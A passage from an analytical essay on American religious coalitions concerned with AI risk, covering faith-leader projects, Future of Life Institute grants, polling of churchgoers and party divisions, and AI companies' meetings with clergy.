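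The second project, Faith Leaders for Secure AI, requires less of its members. Pastors who join don't have to give money, endorse a policy or say anything in public. The Alliance for Secure AI, a secular advocacy group, convenes the project, which held its first online meeting on June 23, 2026. Its "founding voice" is Michael Grayston, the Texas pastor who worries about teenagers and AI friends. The project offers pastors a handbook with sermon ideas and an eight-week study for small groups.

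That will bring in more names, but they may mean as little as many of the ECI's signatures did, since a member of this coalition can remain a "private signatory" who reads a monthly digest. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* claims that Catholic, mainline and evangelical leaders across the country use the handbook. This claim needs some caution because the page looks like a draft, with a placeholder where a newspaper quotation should go.

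The alliance has found a good biblical text, though, in comparing pastors to Ezekiel, whom God made a watchman. In Ezekiel 33, a watchman who sees an army coming and doesn't blow the trumpet is responsible for the deaths that follow. The story suits the risk of losing control of AI better than the idea of stewardship does, because the watchman's duty is to warn people before anyone has been hurt. But that duty begins when he sees the army, so the comparison still depends on whether there is evidence of the danger.

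### Who pays and who publicizes

Secular AI safety groups had a hand in most of these efforts:

| Effort | Known link to a secular AI safety group |
|---|---|
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | FLI hosts it and sent it to journalists |
| Letter on state laws, June 2025 | None known |
| Ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI launched it |
| Rome statement, October 2025 | None known, though its red line resembles FLI's |
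| Letter on state laws, November 2025 | Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized it |
| Letter on weapons, April 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized it, and FLI's faith liaison signed it |
| Religious Voices and Responsible AI | FLI paid for it |
| Faith Leaders for Secure AI | The Alliance for Secure AI convenes it |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has become an important source of money for religious coalitions on AI. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. The sixteen winning projects include Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu ones. New Polity, a Catholic media group, will hold an event in Washington to celebrate Pope Leo's encyclical. Wheaton College, an evangelical school, will write a course for pastors on the psychological and spiritual dangers of AI companions.

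FLI required applicants to identify moral "red lines" that AI must not cross. Each group could choose its own, but FLI offered the Trump letter's sentence about uncontrollable machines as a model. Because the application focused on limits to AI, a theologian who thought superintelligence would be a blessing would have had trouble completing it. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying or on candidates.

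The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint project on AI, according to its *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). The foundation's director and a fellow of the project had both signed the letters on state laws and weapons. FLI published the grant afterwards, in July 2026, so it isn't evidence that money produced the signatures, though an opponent could easily make it sound that way.

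In September 2026 the evangelical news outlet WORLD ran the headline *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit*. The Gospel Coalition is a popular evangelical website, and the grant, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), helps pay for a podcast, a retreat, a women's conference and training for ministry leaders. "Anti-AI" is a crude label for FLI, which supports AI that people can use as a tool. But many readers will see only the headline, and the word "confirms" makes an ordinary grant sound secret.

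Evangelicals have argued about funders before. In ChurchLeaders' *Christianity Today Nixes Buyout Offer From Canon Press*, one conservative critic calls the magazine's grants from the Hewlett Foundation "absolutely troubling", and another complains that the left wins over naive Christians by calling its causes gospel issues or pro-life issues. Hewlett also funded the ECI, so this complaint has lasted about twenty years. FLI is harder to attack in this way because it has no history with abortion comparable to Hewlett's. Groups that take FLI's money should still disclose it, as the Religious Voices website does, before an opponent reveals it.

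Outside money also comes from the other side of the argument. The Southern Baptists' ethics commission (ERLC), which Richard Land ran when he fought the ECI, says on its website that it used $24,000 from the Charles Koch Foundation to develop and launch a statement of AI principles in 2019. More than 70 evangelical leaders signed the statement. Charles Koch also co-founded Americans for Prosperity, which later argued for preemption. The grant does not show that the Southern Baptists were working for Koch, and the same reasoning applies to people who take money from FLI.

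Religious institutions also fund some of the work and do some of it themselves. The Institute for Ethics and the Common Good at Notre Dame, a Catholic university, gives grants for Christian projects on AI. In *Give to TGC's AI Initiative*, The Gospel Coalition asks its readers to support its podcast and a book on AI. *Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak 2026) reports that the Jesuits of the United States and Canada wrote to congressional leaders eight days after the Vatican released Leo's encyclical, about what it meant for AI policy.

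### Whether this uses believers

A person who doesn't believe in God but wants religious voters to oppose superintelligence may be tempted to say whatever works. For example, one writer on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, built a website with a chatbot that claimed to be Jesus. He was raised Christian but is now agnostic. He hoped Christians would recognize the chatbot as the Antichrist and then support regulation, and that the Vatican would send priests a warning.

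The Christians who replied disliked the idea. One, who was raised evangelical and is now Catholic, said this introduction would have made AI risk harder to take seriously, because anybody can claim to be Jesus. The same person objected that people shouldn't push beliefs they don't share in a direction that suits them, and predicted that the most thoughtful Christians would notice. Another pointed out that Christians who study the end times expect a personal Satan, whereas a killer AI sounds more like a meteor. The writer took the criticism well and said he would consider dropping the idea.

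The objection about honesty applies to more than silly websites. Suppose an atheist campaigner tells a church that superintelligence insults the image of God. She may be right about what the church believes, but she doesn't believe the argument herself, and she would have to admit that if the congregation asked. She could instead tell them why she is afraid and ask how they see it in light of their faith. That would deceive nobody, and she might learn something. FLI's grants mostly work this way, although FLI clearly prefers certain answers.

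Defenders of the coalitions can argue that believers already had these worries. The Southern Baptists' ethics commission launched its statement of principles in 2019, years before FLI's call for religious projects. The pastor whom Higgins interviewed in South Carolina preached about AI because his congregation kept asking about it. The letters also differ from what a secular sponsor would have written. FLI wants to stop the race to superintelligence, yet it hosts a letter telling Trump to win the AI race. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized a letter on state laws that never mentions catastrophe. If these groups are using believers, they are also giving considerable help to believers' own causes.

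This defense works better for children, work and killing, which clergy plainly have their own reasons to care about. It's harder to tell whether their concern about superintelligence is independent, because the religious statements share so much wording with FLI's. That doesn't make Kim or Moore insincere, since most people who worry about superintelligence learned about it from someone else, just as the ECI's signers learned about warming from scientists. A better sign of independence would be a denomination that debated superintelligence at its own meeting, with its own money, and voted on a position that its members then had to defend at home.

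The weapons letter shows how organizers can needlessly weaken a good cause. Its signers wrote as shepherds, but they included FLI's faith liaison and the economist Glen Weyl, who signed as a co-founder of the Faith Family Technology network. Neither leads a congregation, though both may be devout. The letter would have been more convincing if only clergy had signed it and the advisers had been listed separately.

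## Party loyalty, the AI industry and religious opinion

Religious Americans are uneasy about AI, and most voters in both parties want rules for it. Religion seems to explain little of this, and so far party doesn't explain much either. On climate change, by contrast, being a Republican mattered about ten times as much as being an evangelical. But the parties have begun to divide over the risk of human extinction and over cooperation with other countries, which both bear directly on loss of control of AI. Churchgoers also have to decide how to judge warnings from the companies that build AI, some of which now ask clergy for advice.

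### What religious Americans think of AI

Overall, more Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 40% thought AI would be bad for society and 16% thought it would be good. The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026) reports a more negative result from an Institute for Family Studies survey of voters, with 71% negative and 29% positive. Those voters apparently had to pick a side, since the figures add up to 100%, while more than four in ten of Pew's respondents gave some other answer.

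Churchgoers are worried too, but many like using AI. In Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, 66% of practicing Christians said AI was improving their lives and 57% called it a threat, so at least 23% said both. Among pastors, 72% called it a threat. The figures come from surveys of 1,514 adults and 442 Protestant pastors in late 2025, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*.

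Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,200 people, shows the clearest differences between Protestant traditions. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity* gives the overall share of churchgoers who are concerned.

| Protestant churchgoers | Concerned about AI's influence on Christianity |
|---|---|
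| With evangelical beliefs | 67% |
| Without evangelical beliefs | 55% |
| Presbyterian or Reformed | 64% |
| Baptist | 62% |
| Methodist | 48% |
| All | 61% |

These differences may reflect people's feelings about Christianity more than their feelings about AI. An evangelical who cares deeply about doctrine has more reason to mind a chatbot that misstates it, but she may be no more afraid of superintelligence than a Methodist is.

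Pollsters usually report opinion on AI regulation by party instead of religion. Because most white evangelicals vote Republican, Republicans' answers are a rough substitute for theirs. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* describes a May 2026 poll in which 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats put protecting the public interest ahead of innovation.

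Nobody seems to have published figures on how belief in an AI catastrophe varies by religious tradition. Barna's question about threats doesn't measure this belief, because a pastor who calls AI a threat may be thinking of human extinction or of other pastors using chatbots to write sermons.

### How much religion adds

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, come closest to isolating the effect of religion. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 American adults how worried they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, including job losses, fake election photos, robots that teach small children and robots that become conscious. They estimated how much religiosity mattered among people alike in party, education, sex, race, income, experience with AI and attitudes to science.

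Religiosity and concern were both measured on scales from 1 to 7. Each additional point of religiosity went with 0.08 points more concern, so the most religious people were about half a point more worried than the least religious, while women were about a quarter of a point more worried than men. Being a Republican or a Democrat made no measurable difference to concern. Religiosity also made no difference to support for further AI development.

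The published estimates don't adjust for age, although the researchers asked about it. Religious Americans are older on average, and in earlier surveys older people were warier of AI, so age may explain some of that half point. By Pew's 2026 survey, younger people had become warier than older people, a pattern that would instead hide some of religion's effect. The study also predates Trump's second term, and none of its eight outcomes was people losing control of AI. The closest was conscious robots, but a machine could be conscious and still obey people, or disobey them without being conscious.

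Other research that Palm and colleagues cite suggests that religion can be associated with either fear or acceptance of AI. Strongly religious students in Poland were more prone to fear AI than their classmates were. But in another study, thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations.

Religion also doesn't seem to make people more hostile to technology companies, so campaigners can't count on Christians to resent Silicon Valley more than other people do. In an April 2026 Marquette Law School poll, 74% of people with no religion had an unfavorable opinion of Meta, compared with 59% of born-again Protestants and 58% of Catholics. Most respondents were probably judging Facebook rather than Meta's AI.

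### Where the parties divide

In the same April poll, majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents thought the drawbacks of data centers outweigh their benefits, and 70% of respondents said AI is bad for society. Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, said in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026) that he normally sees the parties on opposite sides of a question.

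Democrats and Republicans are further apart on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act alone. This is a problem for those campaigning about loss of control, because an American limit won't help much if a company abroad builds the same system. It also suggests that Republicans could be receptive to Thiel's warnings about world government. The other division is over extinction, which only liberals have become more worried about in YouGov's polls. Age checks for chatbots avoid both disputes, because people can support them without wanting a treaty or having a view on superintelligence.

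The agreement on regulation may not last. Most evangelicals in the EEN's 2005 poll supported reducing global warming too, but the Republican Party soon turned against climate bills.

People can also change their minds easily about something they seldom think about. In a June poll published by Puck (2026), 4% of voters named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues, compared with 46% who named the cost of living. (Only 2% named abortion, which evangelical organizations have cared about intensely for decades, so a low ranking doesn't mean an issue has no committed supporters.)

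### The White House and its Christian critics

The Trump administration has sided with AI developers on state laws. It had said it would leave states' child safety rules alone. A few months later, it sent Republican lawmakers in Utah a one-sentence memo against HB 286, a bill that would require companies with the most advanced models to publish their plans for limiting harm to children and the public. The White House called the bill "unfixable". The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards* treats this opposition as a broken promise.

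Utah may be a poor guide to how evangelicals would respond to similar pressure, because Latter-day Saints are less attached to Trump. PRRI (2026) found in May that 44% of Latter-day Saints viewed him favorably, compared with 67% of white evangelicals. A Republican legislator in Utah can probably defy the White House more safely than one in Alabama.

David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" lets Republicans dismiss Amodei's proposals without studying AI. Companies do sometimes lobby for rules that keep out smaller rivals, but Congress could exempt small developers by covering only the most advanced systems. If the government could block dangerous training, it would also restrict Amodei's company before it restricted a startup. The systems could be dangerous even if his motives were entirely selfish.

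Russell Moore, who used to run the Southern Baptists' ethics commission and now writes for *Christianity Today*, distrusts the same people Sacks does but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. (He isn't the Johnnie Moore who wrote to Trump about AI.) In February 2025, Russell Moore attacked the ambitions of Elon Musk and other technology leaders in *Tech Broligarchs Want Jesus Out of the Way* (Moore 2025). Nineteen months later, he was willing to believe them about the danger. *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore 2026) asks in its summary why no one cares when the heads of the leading companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control.

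Moore has criticized Trump since 2015, so he was unlikely to follow him on AI. The Family Research Council is a better test of party loyalty. Its president, Tony Perkins, opposed the campaigns on climate and mercury. Yet in June its news site, The Washington Stand, opened *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) with a warning from chief executives that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years.

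The site's writers don't all stress the same danger, though. In an essay for the site, also published in The Christian Post as *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (2026), Robert Maginnis worries that AI will speed up wars between nuclear powers and leave leaders only minutes to interpret an ambiguous incident. He suggests that this may be a greater near-term danger than "some science fiction scenario where machines turn against mankind." He is interested in a proposal by American and Chinese security experts for safeguards on military AI, including a crisis hotline. A reader who fears world government might still accept that kind of international cooperation.

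### What would show that evangelicals are following their party

An evangelical Republican who agrees with Trump about AI may have reached that view on her own. A change of mind after the party takes a clear side would be better evidence of party influence. If Trump campaigned against safety tests for AI, and support for them then fell among evangelical Republicans but not among evangelical Democrats, party loyalty would be the likely reason. If he later changed his position and the same people changed theirs again, it would be hard to attribute the changes to their theology.

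Researchers could study the effect before this happens. They could describe an AI testing rule to a group of evangelical Republicans, tell a random half of them that Trump opposes it, and compare the two halves' answers. They could repeat the experiment with a pastor or the National Association of Evangelicals in place of Trump to see whose opinion has more influence.

The evidence mostly suggests that Republican voters haven't followed their leaders on AI regulation. In June 2025, while Republican leaders were pushing the moratorium on state AI laws, 44% of Trump voters opposed it and 23% supported it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). But 33% weren't sure, which left party leaders many voters to persuade. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that these voters preferred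 candidates who would regulate AI companies. The institute campaigns against preemption of state AI laws, and neither result separates evangelicals from other Trump voters.

Voters in the red-state survey also agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo and Senator Josh Hawley than with those by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI. That's encouraging for religious critics, but President Trump would be a harder opponent. In PRRI's May survey, only 41% of white evangelicals viewed Leo favorably, compared with 67% for Trump. Among white Catholics, 75% viewed Leo favorably and 46% Trump. If the two men clashed openly over AI, Catholics would be much more likely than white evangelicals to listen to the pope.

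Evangelicals' loyalty to Trump also has limits. The New Republic's *Christian Nationalists Are All in on Trump—and Vice Versa* cites a Pew finding that the share of white evangelicals who support all or most of his policies fell from 66% to 58% in the year to January 2026.

YouGov's figures on extinction are the best reason to suspect that party matters more than this suggests. But the change was among liberals, who may have been reacting against technology executives who had grown close to Trump. If so, conservatives weren't following anyone's lead.

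### When the warning comes from the manufacturer

Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately by the early 1980s, but for decades afterward the company told the public the science was too uncertain. Churchgoers who heard a warning about the climate could also hear a rich industry deny it. With AI, industry leaders are giving the warning. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026.

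People tend to believe an admission that could cost the speaker money. An oil executive who played down warming was protecting his sales, while an AI executive who says his product could kill everyone risks regulation, lawsuits and frightened customers. He has also seen systems the public hasn't.

At least one big conservative Christian broadcaster has publicized warnings about AI. The Christian Broadcasting Network, which Pat Robertson founded, ran CBN News' *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026) under the headline claim that AI executives all agree the technology is developing dangerously fast. In Veldman's account of the climate fight, by contrast, Christian broadcasters taught their audiences to doubt the danger.

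But a warning may also help a company, because saying that its product could take over the world tells investors how powerful the product is. Gavin Merrifield, the head of Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about the companies' "'caution' bandwagon", which had appeared just as their investments and proposed share prices were looking shaky. He added that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years.

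Merrifield's second point weakens his first. If people with no shares to sell gave the same warning earlier, the executives can't have invented it to protect their share prices. Merrifield can reasonably question why Amodei spoke when he did, but the timing doesn't affect whether an advanced system could escape human control.

In *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, written for Baptist News Global, Monte (2026) tries to keep suspicious readers on her side by telling those tired of doomsday prophecies that their suspicion is "a form of stewardship". She then asks them to consider that a safety researcher at an AI company puts the odds of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 1 in 10. She also mentions Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned after three years of research at two leading AI companies and wrote that the people building the technology sincerely believe it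 could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon is a better witness for a skeptical church than a chief executive would be, because he left the industry instead of asking people to trust it.

Many churchgoers will wonder why AI executives who warn about the technology don't stop building it. The executives usually answer that a rival would carry on, so only a rule for every company would help. A pastor could fairly reply that anyone who thinks he may be helping to kill his neighbors should quit regardless. That is a reason to think less of the executives, but their warning could still be accurate.

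Engagious's focus groups suggested that the executives may be poor messengers for conservative audiences, however sincere they are. A speaker who tells the story of the escaped model instead of relying on the executives doesn't have to vouch for anyone's character.

### AI companies and AI tools in the churches

The AI industry has approached religious leaders. At the Faith-AI Covenant roundtable in New York, representatives of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI discussed the ethics of AI with leaders of several faiths. Anthropic has also held meetings with religious leaders about how its model, Claude, should behave.

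Another company, Gloo, sells technology to churches and ministries, including AI tools, and is Barna's partner in the research on Christians and AI. Gloo benefits more if pastors see AI as something to use wisely than as something to stop, though that doesn't make Barna's numbers wrong. The partnership also affects what churches learn about their own members. The published findings cover prayer, trust and spiritual growth, and it would be useful if Barna also asked about loss of control over AI.

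Barna found that 41% of pastors use AI to prepare Bible studies, and about four in ten practicing Christians say it has helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. Nearly a third of American adults, and two in five younger adults, consider spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Churchgoers are divided over whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons. In the survey by Lifeway Research, 44% approved and 43% disapproved, according to Christianity Daily.

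Some conservatives object to the industry's attention. The Patriot Post's *Who Will Write the Theology of the AI Age?* (December 2026) argues that Christians already have God's word and don't need Silicon Valley to write their theology. A company that meets with clergy to ask about right and wrong is at least listening, but it chooses the guests and the questions, and it can ignore the answers.

### Whether contact gives churches influence

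Clergy probably have the most to offer on present harms. A priest who has counseled grieving or suicidal people knows things about those conversations that an engineer may not, and a company can change how its chatbot responds without giving up much revenue. Clergy who think nobody should build superintelligence have less to gain from discussing how an AI system should behave, because that discussion starts from the premise that the company will keep building it.

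The Vatican's experience suggests that contact with the industry doesn't always soften criticism. After years of meetings between church leaders and Silicon Valley executives, Leo still condemned the AI race and Paolo Benanti supported a ban on superintelligence. But Leo and Benanti don't depend on the industry for anything. A small church that runs its newsletter, counseling referrals and Bible studies through a company's software is in a weaker position to criticize the industry, and so is a ministry that hopes for a grant.

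Using AI may also change how pastors feel about it. In the survey by Palm and colleagues, people who had used tools such as ChatGPT were less worried about AI and much more supportive of developing it than otherwise similar people who had not. Some of them probably used it because they already liked it, so this doesn't prove that use reduces concern. Pastors can use AI and still worry about it. Many of those Barna surveyed use it, and most call it a threat. A pastor could also support a limit on superintelligence without giving up his chatbot, because the limit would apply to systems far more powerful than anything he needs for a Bible study.

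No one seems to have tracked whether religious leaders become less critical after attending these meetings, or whether the meetings have changed any company's decisions. Clergy could make the effect on companies easier to track by asking for something specific, such as independent tests before every release, and then telling their congregations whether the company agreed.
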